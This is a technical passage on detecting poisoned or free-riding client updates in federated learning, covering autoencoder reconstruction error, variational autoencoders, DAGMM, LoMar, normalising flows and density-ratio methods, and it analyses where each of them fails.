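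Sampling forces neighbouring codes to decode to similar vectors, because during training the decoder receives a slightly different code for the same update each time. A plain autoencoder has no such constraint. The constraint should make it harder for the network to memorise individual training updates, which is useful to a server that has few of them. But sampling can also give the same update a different score each time the server runs the detector. The server can avoid this by using $\mu$ as the code or by averaging the error over many draws.

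Bellafqira and colleagues describe the VAE's error as a probabilistic measure that is more objective than a plain autoencoder's, which seems to overstate the difference. If the decoder models Gaussian noise with fixed variance, the probability of an update given its code depends only on the squared distance between the update and its reconstruction, so the score is the same squared error on another scale.

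The KL term grows quickly as a code moves away from the centre, a distance that reconstruction error doesn't measure. For a code number with $\sigma_j=1$, the term is 0.5 when $\mu_j=1$ and 50 when $\mu_j=10$. However, FedCAM and *FL-CLEANER* use this term only in training and score clients by reconstruction error alone. During training, the term discourages distant codes for normal updates, but the trained encoder can still give an abnormal update a distant code that the decoder rebuilds well.

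The KL term can also prevent the network from learning anything useful, a failure called *posterior collapse*. Suppose the error is 0.05 if the decoder ignores the code and 0.01 if it uses one code number, with $\mu=1$ and $\sigma=0.1$. The KL term for that number is about 2.3. With $\beta=1$, using the code gives a total of 2.31 and ignoring it gives 0.05, so the network learns to ignore it. With $\beta=0.01$, using the code gives 0.033, which is lower than 0.05, so the network learns to use it. *FL-CLEANER* runs into this problem because its inputs produce very small errors, so it starts training at $\beta=0$ and raises $\beta$ later.

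After a collapse, the decoder produces the same average vector for every client, and the score becomes the squared distance from that average. This score can still be a usable detector, much as FedCVAE's untrained network can, so good results from a VAE do not show that it learned the structure of honest updates. Comparing the VAE with plain distance from the mean or median would show whether it did.

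### The 2020 detector and later tests of it

Li, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Detect Malicious Clients for Robust Federated Learning*, switched to a VAE with two 500-unit layers and a 100-number code. They trained it on updates generated centrally by training a copy of the model on data available to the server. This time they reported how well the detector identified attackers, with F1 scores ranging from 0.87, for a backdoor on FEMNIST, to 1.00. If precision and recall were equal, an F1 of 0.87 would mean that the detector missed about one attacker in eight and that about one in eight of the clients it flagged were honest.

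The scores near 1.00 partly reflect how conspicuous the attacks were. The detector flags clients whose error is above the round's mean, and a few very large errors pull that mean above every honest client's error. Both early studies also used small models. They showed that reconstruction error can separate some attackers from honest clients, but they did not show how it performs on large models or against less conspicuous attacks.

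The method has done worse in later tests. *FLDetector* (2022), which proposes a rival detector based on whether a client's updates stay consistent across rounds, includes a retest of the VAE on FEMNIST. Under one untargeted attack, the VAE missed 99% of the attackers when the server used federated averaging and 71% when it used the median, even though the VAE had the advantage of being trained on the clients' joint data. It did catch most of the clients running "A Little Is Enough", an attack designed to stay within the normal spread of updates, so its detections are not limited to large deviations.

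A competitor's retest deserves some suspicion, and *FLDetector* has also done poorly when others tested it. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (2024) reports that it often fails to identify malicious clients accurately, and attributes this to non-IID data. *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* (2025) reports that existing detectors often misclassify honest clients. There is not yet a reliable ranking of these methods.

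Bellafqira and colleagues found another weakness in FedCVAE when they tested it against clients that returned a model with every parameter set to zero. FedCAM, which scores activations, kept the global model's accuracy close to normal, but FedCVAE did not. This is probably because trained weights are mostly small numbers, so an all-zero surrogate lies fairly close to the median and gets a modest score even though the model it represents is useless.

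*FL-CLEANER* reports much better results with activations from every layer. The server trained its own copy of the model on 250 test images and fitted the VAE to the activations from that training. With 30 attackers among 100 clients holding non-IID digit or clothing images, the method caught every attacker in each of four untargeted attacks. It excluded no honest clients during the attacks and fewer than 1% when nobody attacked.

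Only two of the four backdoor tests of *FL-CLEANER* show clear protection. In those two, the backdoor worked on 95.4% and 100% of triggered images without a defence, and on 0.2% and 0.3% with *FL-CLEANER*. In the other two, the backdoor succeeded less than 10% of the time even without a defence, so there was little to prevent. Some other papers report perfect scores. *A Novel Defense Against Poisoning Attacks on Federated Learning* (2024), which applies an autoencoder to heat maps as GradCAM-AE does, reports precision, recall and AUC of 1.0. Perfect scores usually depend as much on how easy the test was as on how good the detector is.

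### Distant updates with no error

Bouman and Heskes show that abnormal vectors are not always harder to rebuild, although all these detectors assume they are, and they prove this for linear autoencoders. A linear autoencoder has no activation functions, so its encoder and decoder only multiply by matrices and add constants. With the best weights, it is equivalent to principal component analysis with $d$ components.

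Let $m$ be the mean of the training updates and let the columns of $V$ be those $d$ components. The columns have length one and are at right angles, so $V^\top V=I$. The autoencoder rebuilds a vector $x$ as

$$\hat x=m+VV^\top(x-m).$$

Now take any vector of the form $a=m+Vc$, where $c$ is a list of $d$ numbers. Substituting it gives

$$\hat a=m+VV^\top Vc=m+Vc=a ,$$

so its error is exactly zero. Nothing in this calculation limits the size of $c$. The vector $Vc$ is as long as $c$ is, and the training updates are finite in number, so a large enough $c$ puts $a$ farther from all of them than any chosen distance. The learned subspace extends forever in every one of its directions, and the autoencoder rebuilds all of it perfectly.

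In the two-coordinate example the learned subspace is the diagonal line. The table shows what the autoencoder does with five updates.

| Update | Rebuilt as | Error | Length | Distance from (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1.1, 0.9), honest | (1, 1) | 0.02 | 1.4 | 0.14 |
| (1.9, 0.1) | (1, 1) | 1.62 | 1.9 | 1.3 |
| (11, 9) | (10, 10) | 2.00 | 14.2 | 12.8 |
| (10, 10) | (10, 10) | 0 | 14.1 | 12.7 |
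| (−1, −1) | (−1, −1) | 0 | 1.4 | 2.8 |

The update (10, 10) is about 90 times as far from the centre as the honest one, yet its reconstruction error is lower. Ranking clients by error would place it among the least suspicious.

Reconstruction error does catch some oversized updates. The update (11, 9) is the honest one multiplied by ten, and its error is 100 times larger. A random vector is even easier to detect. In a space of 3,000 dimensions, a 32-dimensional subspace contains on average only about 1% of a random vector's squared length, and the rest appears as error, so added noise is an easy test. The dangerous updates lie along the same directions as honest ones but are much too large or reversed.

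Autoencoders used in practice are non-linear, so Bouman and Heskes also trained non-linear ones. Their first experiments used two-dimensional data with 100 points per cluster, and the autoencoder compressed each point to a single number. With ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged, they found regions of almost perfect reconstruction well outside the data. In one case the error there was lower than in much of the region the normal points occupied. Their explanation is that no more units switch on or off beyond the edge of the data, so the network behaves like a linear one there. Li and colleagues also used ReLU units in their 2019 detector.

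Sigmoid units, whose output levels off for large inputs, did not produce the same far-off regions, but when the data formed two clusters, they left a band of low error between the clusters. A federated system could plausibly have such clusters, for instance if its clients are hospitals using two kinds of scanner. An update halfway between the clusters might then get a low score even though no honest client produces anything like it.

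Bouman and Heskes then trained a convolutional autoencoder on images of the digits 4, 5 and 7. They searched its code space, decoded a point where the error was low, and obtained an image that looked like none of the three digits. Its error was 0.014, while the lowest error on a training image was 8.47. (These errors are presumably summed over pixels, since an average over pixels between 0 and 1 cannot exceed 1.) The code had only two numbers, so too wide a bottleneck cannot explain the result. A network trained on 0s and 1s similarly reconstructed a mixture of the two digits with an error of 0.022, while the lowest error on a training image was 1.61.

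These failures did not occur in every run. They depended on the random starting weights and the digits chosen, and some low-error regions vanished after one pass over the data and came back after the next. An operator cannot tell from good scores on honest updates whether the trained network has such a region. None of the experiments used client updates, and a deliberate search finds the worst case rather than the typical one. Still, the linear proof applies to vectors of any kind, and there is no apparent reason why non-linear networks would handle updates more safely.

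Bouman and Heskes recommend running this search before relying on an autoencoder. A federated server would look for vectors that the detector rebuilds well but that lie far from every stored honest update. A grid search is impossible with a code of 32 or 100 numbers, so they suggest an optimisation method. Finding nothing would be reassuring but would not prove that no such vector exists.

### Checking size and position as well

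Reconstruction error measures how far an update lies from the learned subspace, but not how far along the subspace it lies. Averaging uses the whole update, so a large component along the subspace can do as much damage as one away from it. The simplest remedy is to check each update's length separately. Honest updates in the example have lengths of about 1.4, so the update (10, 10), with a length of 14.1, stands out.

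Scaling every update to length one before scoring discards the length, so it is not a substitute. It is safe only if the server also scales the updates it averages, or rejects updates with extreme lengths first.

*FL-CLEANER* limits the size of its inputs differently. It subtracts the geometric median from the activations and passes the result through a sigmoid, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. This limits how far any input can lie from the training data. However, deviations of 10 and 100 both become 1.00 after rounding, so the detector can identify an extreme activation but not measure how extreme it is.

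A length check does not help with the last row of the table. The update (−1, −1) is an honest update with its sign reversed, and it has the same length as (1, 1) and zero error. For a linear autoencoder, writing $P=VV^\top$ for the projection onto the learned directions, the leftover part of a reversed update is

$$(I-P)(-x-m)=-(I-P)(x-m)-2(I-P)m .$$

The first term on the right has the same length as the leftover part of the honest update, so only the second term can reveal the reversal. The second term is zero if the mean lies within the learned directions, as it does here. If honest updates varied horizontally instead, the learned line would be $x_2=1$, and the detector would rebuild (−1, −1) as (−1, 1) and give it an error of 4.

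This may explain part of the success against sign-flipping in the 2019 study. Li and colleagues flipped the signs of whole parameter vectors, whose mean is mostly the shared model. That mean is large, and much of it probably lies outside the directions in which clients differ.

Checking the code would catch both zero-error updates in the table, because their codes are 10 and −1, whereas honest codes lie near 1. Bouman and Heskes caution that distance or density in the code space does not always work either, because an abnormal vector can have a code close to those of normal data. For example, the update (1.9, 0.1) has a code of exactly 1 and can be detected only by its error, so the server needs to measure both.

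Alsulaimawi (2024), in *Federated Learning with Anomaly Detection via Gradient and Reconstruction Analysis*, combines a size check with reconstruction error and claims 15% better detection accuracy than existing methods. But the autoencoder in that system reconstructs each client's data, not its update, so the result is not evidence about scoring updates. Each client also trains the autoencoder on its own dataset, so a server that cannot see the data would have to trust a possibly hostile client to report the error honestly.

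### Whether an attacker must be conspicuous or harmless

In their 2020 paper, Li and colleagues made the more ambitious claim that any update different enough from honest ones to do serious damage will be easy to detect, so an attacker who avoids detection can do little harm. If this were true in general, a detector's misses would hardly matter.

The argument is reasonable for the crude attacks they tested, because random noise has to be large to ruin an average, and large random noise lies almost entirely outside the learned subspace. They support the general claim only with a theorem about linear regression, whose proof they omit. Extending that theorem to neural networks and autoencoders requires assuming that both harm and reconstruction error grow with distance from the honest updates.

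The zero-error updates already contradict the assumption about reconstruction error. The assumption about harm is doubtful even for linear regression. If $w^*$ is the best set of coefficients and $\Sigma$ is the matrix of average products of the input features, moving to $w$ raises the mean squared prediction error by

$$(w-w^*)^\top\Sigma\,(w-w^*).$$

If two uncorrelated features have mean zero and variances of 100 and 1, changing the first feature's coefficient by 0.1 raises the mean squared prediction error by 1, while the same change to the second raises it by 0.01. A detector that measures distance in parameters gives both changes the same score because they are equally far from the honest coefficients, even though the first adds a hundred times as much error.

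The argument fits backdoors even less well, because their harm barely shows up in average loss. This probably helps explain why the lowest F1 score in the 2020 study was for a backdoor. The argument also applies only to individual updates, but small shifts can add up when several clients coordinate them.

The retest in *FLDetector* provides a direct counterexample, because the untargeted attack whose participants the VAE mostly missed still did serious damage. With median aggregation and no detector, it cut the global model's accuracy on FEMNIST from 64.4% to 14.3%.

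*A Four-Pronged Defense Against Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning* (2023) assumes that attackers can mount an effective attack by adding tiny changes to an honest update. It treats such updates as too hard to separate from honest ones, so it tries to repair them. After other checks have removed the obvious attackers, an autoencoder reconstructs each remaining client's normalised momentum vector, a running average of its updates. The method then splits the clients into two groups by reconstruction error and replaces the vectors in the high-error group with their reconstructions.

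Repair avoids excluding an honest client, but it can still erase what was distinctive about that client's data. In the two-coordinate example, it would replace (1.1, 0.9) with (1, 1). This removes the tampering if that caused the difference, but if the difference came from a hospital with an unusual group of patients, it removes what the model could have learned from them.

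## Scoring updates by density in a learned low-dimensional space

A density model can score each client's update using both its autoencoder code and its reconstruction error. Both are needed because the error misses abnormal updates that lie along the learned directions, and the code alone misses those that lie off them. The density model estimates how common each combination of code and error is among the clients' updates, and gives rare combinations a high *energy*, the negative logarithm of their density.

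In the earlier two-coordinate example, honest updates lie near (1, 1) and the autoencoder reconstructs everything on the diagonal. The table adds the cosine similarity between each update and its reconstruction.

| Update | Code | Distance to copy | Cosine with copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1.1, 0.9), honest | 1 | 0.14 | 0.995 |
| (1.9, 0.1) | 1 | 1.27 | 0.74 |
| (10, 10) | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| (−1, −1) | −1 | 0 | 1 |

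Each abnormal update differs clearly from the honest one in at least one column. Energy can also flag a suspiciously low error. If honest updates have errors around 10 with a standard deviation of 1, an update with an error of 2 is very improbable, but ranking by error would place it among the most normal.

### Why the server compresses updates first

Estimating the density around an update requires other updates nearby, and in a high-dimensional space there are almost none. If updates are spread evenly over a cube with sides of length 1, a smaller cube containing 10% of them has sides of length 0.1 in one dimension, 0.46 in three dimensions, and 0.98 in 100 dimensions. The last cube covers 98% of the range of every coordinate, so it is too large to count as a neighbourhood.

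Iwata and Yamanaka (2019) note in *Supervised Anomaly Detection based on Deep Autoregressive Density Estimators* that researchers long considered density estimation unsuitable for high-dimensional data, and that neural networks have since improved it greatly. But those networks need many examples, and a server with 100 clients has only 100 updates to learn from. Compressing each update to a few numbers makes the estimate feasible. The reconstruction features restore a little of what these numbers leave out, since they measure how much of the update the autoencoder lost, though not which part.

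### How DAGMM computes an energy

Zong, Song and colleagues (2018) combined these ideas in *Deep Autoencoding Gaussian Mixture Model for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* (DAGMM). A Gaussian mixture describes data as several overlapping bell-shaped clusters, or *components*. DAGMM encodes an update $x_i$, rebuilds it as $\hat x_i$, and appends the reconstruction features to the code. It then models the resulting short vector $z_i$ with the mixture.

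A small *estimation network* reads $z_i$ and predicts $\gamma_{ik}$, the probability that update $i$ belongs to component $k$. From these memberships DAGMM calculates each component's share of the $N$ updates, its mean and its covariance:

$$\phi_k=\frac1N\sum_i\gamma_{ik},\qquad \mu_k=\frac{\sum_i\gamma_{ik}z_i}{\sum_i\gamma_{ik}},\qquad \Sigma_k=\frac{\sum_i\gamma_{ik}(z_i-\mu_k)(z_i-\mu_k)^\top}{\sum_i\gamma_{ik}} .$$

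For example, four updates might have one-dimensional $z$ values of 0, 0.2, 2.0 and 2.2. If the network gives them memberships of 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1 in the first component, that component has a share of 0.5 and a mean of 0.30. With memberships of 1, 1, 0 and 0, the mean would be 0.10. The standard way to fit a mixture is to alternate between updating the memberships and updating the mixture's parameters. If a network predicts the memberships instead, gradient descent can train the autoencoder and the mixture together.

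The energy of an update is

$$E(z)=-\ln\sum_k\phi_k\,\frac{\exp\!\big(-\tfrac12(z-\mu_k)^\top\Sigma_k^{-1}(z-\mu_k)\big)}{\sqrt{\det(2\pi\Sigma_k)}} .$$

With one component, one dimension, mean 0 and standard deviation 1, this reduces to $E(z)=\tfrac12\ln 2\pi+z^2/2$. An update at the mean has an energy of 0.92, and one three standard deviations away has an energy of 0.92 + 4.5 = 5.42, which corresponds to a density about 90 times lower. The absolute values depend on the scale of the code. If the standard deviation were 0.1, the same two updates would have energies of −1.38 and 3.12, so a threshold from one fit cannot simply carry over to another.

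Training minimises a loss with three parts:

$$J=\frac1N\sum_i\lVert x_i-\hat x_i\rVert^2+\frac{\lambda_1}{N}\sum_iE(z_i)+\lambda_2\sum_k\sum_j\frac{1}{(\Sigma_k)_{jj}} .$$

The first part rewards accurate reconstruction and the second rewards codes that are probable under the mixture. The third penalises small variances, because otherwise the encoder could reduce the energy by squeezing all the codes together, without learning anything useful. In the one-dimensional case, the average energy over the fitted updates is $\tfrac12\ln(2\pi\sigma^2)+\tfrac12$. Reducing $\sigma$ from 1 to 0.01 lowers it from 1.42 to −3.19, even though no update has become easier to tell apart from the others. With weights of $\lambda_1=0.1$ and $\lambda_2=0.005$, this reduction would lower the weighted energy term by 0.46 but raise the weighted penalty by 50. If reconstruction is ignored, the sum of these two terms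 is smallest at $\sigma^2=2\lambda_2/\lambda_1$, which is 0.1 here.

The penalty also stops a component from fitting only an isolated update. Such a component would have almost no variance, so the density at that update would be extremely high, and a lone free-rider would get the lowest energy in the round.

### Results that others could not reliably repeat

Zong and colleagues tested DAGMM on KDDCUP, a set of network connection records in which the detector looks for a minority class. DAGMM reached an F1 score of 0.937, compared with 0.734 for a pre-trained autoencoder that scored records by reconstruction error. KDDCUP has about 494,000 records of 120 dimensions each, or roughly 4,100 records per dimension, while a round with 100 clients and the 199,210-parameter digit network has only one update for about every 2,000 dimensions. The KDDCUP result is therefore weak evidence of how DAGMM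 would perform on client updates.

Even on KDDCUP the result is unstable. *Detecting Anomalies Through Contrast in Heterogeneous Data* (Datta, Muthiah and Ramakrishnan, 2021) reports ten runs of DAGMM with five components, with F1 scores ranging from 0.37 to 0.97 and a mean of 0.78. Only two runs came within a percentage point of the original 0.937 or beat it. With two components the mean was 0.75. Datta and colleagues were promoting a rival method, but they published every run, and the best ones show that their implementation could reach the original performance.

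*Comparison of Anomaly Detectors* (2020) also matched DAGMM's original performance, but with high variance between random starting points. The original paper did not link to reference code, and the four replications that the comparison found were all tailored to KDDCUP. *Self-Organizing Map assisted Deep Autoencoding Gaussian Mixture Model for Intrusion Detection* (2020) reports a mean F1 of 0.77 for DAGMM on one set of network records, with a standard deviation of 0.10, and a mean of 0.90 on another, with a standard deviation of 0.01. The instability therefore depends on the data, and an operator cannot know in advance how unstable DAGMM will be.

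DAGMM training sometimes fails. *Anomaly Detection via Gumbel Noise Score Matching* (2023) found that most implementations often produced invalid numbers and that one never converged on any dataset. It attributes the failures to inverting the covariance matrix. The variance penalty only partly fixes this, because it applies only to the diagonal of each matrix. Two features can each have a variance well above zero and still be perfectly correlated, in which case the matrix has no inverse. DAGMM's reconstruction features seem at risk of this, since both measure how badly the autoencoder rebuilt the same update.

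*Comparison of Anomaly Detectors* kept the code to one or two numbers because the covariances were more likely to break down with longer codes. It also suggests that the penalty may make the detector less sensitive by favouring mixtures with a wide spread. This is especially plausible for the reconstruction features, because the encoder can spread out the codes just by rescaling them, but can spread out the errors only by reconstructing some normal examples worse than others.

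A small number of clients adds to these problems. A mixture with $K$ components in $d$ dimensions has $K\big(\tfrac{d(d+1)}{2}+d+1\big)-1$ free parameters. With four components, a one-number code and three extra features, there are 59 parameters to estimate from 100 clients. A ten-number code raises the total to 419. A minimum check when using DAGMM on updates is to run it from several random starts and see whether it flags the same clients each time.

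### The free-rider study

In their free-rider study, Lin and colleagues also applied DAGMM to the updates of 100 clients, which trained a two-layer network with close to 200,000 parameters on the MNIST digit images. The clients had similar data in one setting, while in the other most clients held images of a single digit and the rest held at most two. The server flattened each update into one vector and kept no record of earlier rounds. Lin and colleagues usually compared scores at round 5, early in training, and at round 80, when the model had almost converged.

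DAGMM gave its highest energy to the free-rider that sent small random numbers, even though the autoencoder reconstructed that update best. Lin and colleagues suggest that the cosine feature helped, because the angle between a random update and its reconstruction could differ from the angles for honest updates. A simpler possible explanation is that an error far below everyone else's is improbable, and improbably low errors raise the energy just as improbably high ones do. DAGMM also caught a free-rider whose random numbers had the same spread as honest updates, whether or not the clients had similar data.

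Recycled updates, which repeat the last average update scaled by the server's learning rate $\eta$, were harder to detect. At $\eta=0.3$, DAGMM missed one at round 5. A recycled update points in much the same direction as honest ones, so the cosine feature does not help, and it is small enough for the autoencoder to reconstruct easily. But its entries have a much smaller standard deviation than those of honest updates, so Lin and colleagues appended each update's standard deviation to $z$ and named the result STD-DAGMM.

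| Free-riders among 100 clients | DAGMM | STD-DAGMM |
|---|---|---|
| One, random numbers | Caught | Caught |
| One, recycled update, $\eta=0.3$ | Missed at round 5 | Caught |
| One, recycled update, $\eta=1$ | Caught | Caught |
| One, recycled update with added noise | Missed at rounds 5 and 80 | Caught |
| Twenty, recycled updates with added noise | No threshold separates the groups | No threshold separates the groups, but higher AUC |

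When an update's entries average close to zero, their standard deviation is almost equal to the update's length divided by the square root of the number of parameters. STD-DAGMM is therefore mostly DAGMM with a measure of update size added. The standard deviation alone was not enough, because at $\eta=1$ the recycled update's standard deviation overlapped with those of the honest updates before round 10.

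When clients held different digits, the recycled update had a lower spread than honest updates even at $\eta=1$, because averaging keeps what the updates share and cancels most of what is specific to each client. If the client-specific part makes up three quarters of an honest update's variance and is independent between clients, the average of 100 updates has about half the standard deviation of a single update.

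The result with added noise is more puzzling, because the noise gave the free-rider about the same standard deviation as an honest client, so the extra feature should have added little information. Yet the free-rider ranked in the middle with DAGMM and at the top with STD-DAGMM. Lin and colleagues do not explain why, and they do not report repeated runs. DAGMM's results vary a lot from run to run elsewhere, so part of the difference may be due to chance.

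With 20 free-riders, both detectors gave some free-riders lower energies than some honest clients. STD-DAGMM separated the groups better at both rounds, but its AUC fell as the share of free-riders grew. The mixture may contribute to this decline, because twenty similar updates can occupy their own component with a mixture weight of 0.2. If honest clients fill a component of the same shape with a weight of 0.8, the free-riders' energy is higher by only $\ln 4$, or 1.4. This is less than the increase in an honest client's energy from being two standard deviations from its component's mean.

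In another test, clients joined rounds at random, as they do in some schemes for differential privacy, which adds noise to hide whether any one client took part. A free-rider then received the global model only occasionally, so the change it recycled covered several rounds and was unusually large. Both detectors caught all 20 free-riders. Random participation made detection easier, so the result does not show that either detector works well under privacy noise.

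Lin and colleagues acknowledge that they used only one dataset and one small network. They also assumed that free-riders never train honestly and do not coordinate. The larger limitation is that every abnormal update in the study was fabricated, whereas poisoned updates come from real training. The results are therefore evidence only about free-riders, and Lin and colleagues propose testing STD-DAGMM on poisoning as future work.

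### Comparing each client with its neighbours

Li, Qu and colleagues (2022), in *LoMar*, estimate density without training a neural network. LoMar finds the $k$ updates closest to client $i$'s update and compares the density there with the density around those neighbours. It does this separately for each output label $r$, using only the parameters $u_i^r$ that serve that label. The estimate is

$$q(u_i^r)=\frac1k\sum_{j=1}^{k}K\!\left(\frac{u_i^r-u_{i,j}^r}{h}\right),$$

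where $u_{i,j}$ is the $j$-th neighbour. The kernel $K$ places a small bump on each neighbour and the bandwidth $h$ sets its width, so $q$ is large when many neighbours are close. The score is the neighbours' average density divided by the client's own, multiplied over the $R$ labels:

$$F(i)=\prod_{r=1}^{R}\frac{\tfrac1k\sum_j q(u_{i,j}^r)}{q(u_i^r)} .$$

A client in a typical position scores about 1. If its density on one label is a quarter of its neighbours' and its other labels are ordinary, it scores 4.

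Anyone implementing LoMar should check the direction of the score. This formula gives isolated clients high scores, but the published rule keeps clients at or above the threshold. Using both as printed would keep the isolated clients and discard the ordinary ones. The published results suggest that the experiments used a version in which the formula and the rule agree.

Using a ratio protects honest clients in sparse groups. If one kind of hospital sends updates that vary ten times as much as another's, its updates will have low density, but so will their neighbours, and the ratio stays near 1. It can also protect attackers who send similar updates. If attackers outnumber the $k$ neighbours LoMar examines, an attacker's neighbours may all be other attackers, and its ratio will also be near 1. Li, Qu and colleagues allow $k$ to be as large as 40% of the clients, to match the largest number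 of attackers they expect.

Multiplying over labels can also rank a client with mild anomalies on many labels above one with a severe anomaly on a single label, which is what relabelling one digit should produce. A client whose density is 80% of its neighbours' on each of ten labels scores $1.25^{10}$, or 9.3, more than twice the score of a client with one severe anomaly.

In the main test on MNIST, 100 malicious clients that relabelled one digit as another joined 1,000 honest ones. Accuracy on the attacked digit was 7.8% without a defence and 5.1% with Krum. With LoMar it was 97.7%, close to the 98.2% measured without an attack, and overall accuracy was 91.2%, compared with 93.1%. The model was a logistic regression, in which every digit has its own block of weights, so relabelling affects the same weights that LoMar examines. On face images with a deeper network, accuracy on the attacked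 labels was 83.9% with LoMar and below 80% with the other defences.

LoMar did worse against clients that tampered with their updates directly. On MNIST, accuracy on the attacked digit fell to 63.3% with the highest share of attackers tested. Accuracy also fell quickly for every defence as each client's data became more concentrated on one label, though LoMar's fell more slowly than the others'. Li, Qu and colleagues think the defences were discarding honest clients with unbalanced data.

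### What a normalising flow would add

A Gaussian mixture assumes that each cluster is elliptical, and it can perform badly when the clusters have other shapes. Datta and colleagues show this with a two-dimensional example in which the normal points form two lopsided clusters. A mixture with the correct number of components had an average precision (the area under the precision-recall curve) below 0.5, while distance to the nearest of two cluster centres scored 0.86.

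A *normalising flow* can fit more complicated shapes. It is an invertible network $f$ that transforms the data until they follow a simple distribution $p_U$, usually a standard normal. The density of the original vector is then

$$\ln p(z)=\ln p_U(f(z))+\ln\left|\det\frac{\partial f}{\partial z}\right| .$$

The determinant measures how much $f$ stretches space around $z$. If $f$ doubles distances near a point on a line, it halves the density there, so the formula doubles the transformed density to recover the original. With $f(z)=(z-\mu)/\sigma$, the formula gives the ordinary Gaussian energy, and a longer chain of transformations can turn the Gaussian into distributions with other shapes.

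Iwata and Yamanaka point out that a flow computes the density exactly, whereas a variational autoencoder gives only a lower bound. Unlike DAGMM, a flow also doesn't need to invert a covariance matrix or fix the number of mixture components. However, every layer must be invertible and have a Jacobian determinant that is easy to calculate.

However, a flow cannot compress an update, because an invertible network outputs as many numbers as it receives. A server would still need to shorten each update before applying the flow. A flexible flow fitted to 100 updates could also memorise them by placing a narrow peak of density on each one, much as a mixture component can collapse onto a single point. With so few examples, the extra flexibility might well make the detector worse. *Autoregressive* models, which predict each coordinate from the ones before it, also give exact densities, and Iwata and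 Yamanaka judged them more accurate than flows in 2019.

### Why an improbable update need not be abnormal

All these methods assume that a better density estimate gives a better detector. Le Lan and Dinh (2020) show in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* that detection can fail even when the estimate is exact. Density is probability per unit of volume, so changing the units or coordinates used to describe the data changes its density.

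For example, suppose the logarithms of the lengths of honest updates follow a standard normal distribution, and two clients send updates of length 0.22 and 1.

| Length | Density on the logarithmic scale | Density on the ordinary scale |
|---|---|---|
| 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.58 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The shorter update is the more suspicious of the two on the logarithmic scale but the less suspicious on the ordinary scale. Both densities are exact and describe the same clients, and the mathematics doesn't determine which scale is right.

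Le Lan and Dinh prove that an invertible transformation can produce almost any ranking of points by density. One such transformation gives every point the same density. In two or more dimensions, another can swap the densities of a normal point and an abnormal one without changing the overall distribution. Forcing codes to follow a standard normal distribution, as a variational autoencoder or a flow does, therefore does not determine which updates are abnormal.

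They also construct an image that is almost entirely black with a few white pixels. A human viewer would see the white pixels as the anomalies. But the white pixels' colour values fall within a tiny range, so their density is as high as that of the black pixels, and a perfect density model flags a shade of dark grey instead. Free-riders could escape detection in the same way. If the codes of 99 honest clients are spread evenly over an interval of length 10 and one free-rider's code always falls within an interval of length 0.1, the density is about 0.1 in both places.

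These are proofs that bad coordinates exist, and Le Lan and Dinh concede that people rarely design features to mislead a detector. Choosing sensible coordinates can reasonably be seen as how expert knowledge enters the method, but this defends hand-chosen features better than it defends DAGMM, where training chooses the coordinates to make reconstruction accurate and energy low. Neither goal has much to do with whether a client is faulty. Two runs can learn different coordinates and so rank the clients differently, which may be part of why the results vary so much.

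Experiments with images have exposed a related problem. Le Lan and Dinh cite several studies in which models trained on CIFAR-10 photographs could not identify pictures of house numbers as foreign. In one of them, Nalisnick and colleagues found that such models can even give the house numbers a higher likelihood than the photographs.

The same thing can happen with updates. Suppose a server models 3,000 sampled coordinates as independent, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The average energy is then 4,257 for an honest update and 3,132 for a recycled update with half the spread. An update of all zeros has the lowest energy, 2,757, so it is the most probable under this model even though it is useless. Honest clients practically never send such an update, because 3,000 random coordinates are extremely unlikely to all fall near zero.

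### Typicality tests and density ratios

Nalisnick and colleagues responded with a *typicality test*, which flags updates with unusually low energy as well as those with unusually high energy. In the example, the energies of honest updates have a standard deviation of about 39, so the recycled update lies 29 standard deviations below the mean and is easy to catch.

The test matters most in high dimensions. In a three-dimensional Gaussian code, the energy at the centre is only about 1.2 standard deviations below the average, so it is normal for an honest client's code to fall near the centre. This is another reason to compress updates before estimating density.

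The typicality test still reduces each update to one number. Reversing an update leaves its energy unchanged in this example, so the test cannot detect the reversal. Shifting one of the 3,000 coordinates by ten standard deviations raises the energy by 50 on average, or 1.3 standard deviations of the energy, which would not stand out either. Le Lan and Dinh add that the test depends on the choice of coordinates, as ordinary density scoring does. If a transformation makes the density uniform, every update has exactly the typical energy and passes.

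A *density ratio* avoids that problem. It divides the density of honest updates by the density of a *background* distribution that describes what anomalies might look like. Changing coordinates multiplies both densities by the same factor, which cancels. In the example with lengths, suppose the logarithm of the length has a normal background distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 3. On either scale, the ratio is then 1.1 for the update of length 0.22 and 3.0 for the update of length 1, so the shorter update is more suspicious.

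Choosing the background is the difficult part. Le Lan and Dinh note that it requires an explicit guess about how anomalies are distributed, and that plain density scoring also involves a guess, because it is equivalent to assuming a uniform background in whatever coordinates the data use. Datta and colleagues create a background by randomly altering normal records, then train a classifier to distinguish the altered records from the real ones. Across five sets of network records, their method's mean average precision was 0.85, compared with 0.57 for DAGMM and 0.70 for a plain autoencoder. A server could build a background from simulated faults, such as reversed, scaled and recycled updates, but the ratio would then be most reliable for faults that resemble the simulations.

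A density model can also learn from real anomalies. Iwata and Yamanaka train theirs to give normal examples a high density and a few labelled anomalies a lower one. Using three labelled anomalies for training on each of 16 datasets, they report better detection than existing methods. None of the datasets contained client updates, but an operator who has confirmed a few bad clients could try the same approach.

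Researchers disagree about whether more accurate density models would fix these failures. Le Lan and Dinh cite concurrent work showing that no test can beat chance against a completely unspecified distribution of outliers. That work nevertheless attributes the failures on images to inaccurate density models, because it assumes that outlier images lie where the true density of the training data is zero. Le Lan and Dinh reply that adding even slight noise to the data makes the density positive everywhere. Honest and malicious client updates seem more likely to overlap than photographs and house numbers do. A client that poisons a few labels and an honest client whose labels contain mistakes can send nearly the same vector, and even a perfect density model would then give them nearly the same score.

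## Obtaining clean training updates and setting the threshold

Autoencoders and density models learn from examples what a normal update looks like, so the server needs examples it can trust. It also needs a threshold to decide from each anomaly score whether an update is abnormal. Abnormal updates among the examples distort both the scores and any threshold the server derives from them.

### Where normal updates can come from

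The server can simulate updates by training on public data, reuse updates it stored in earlier rounds, or fit the detector to the current round.

Simulated updates are the easiest to keep clean, because the server does the training itself and an attacker can corrupt them only by tampering with the public data. Making them representative is harder. The public data must resemble the clients' data, including the differences between clients, and the simulated training must use the same starting model, step size and number of passes as the real training.

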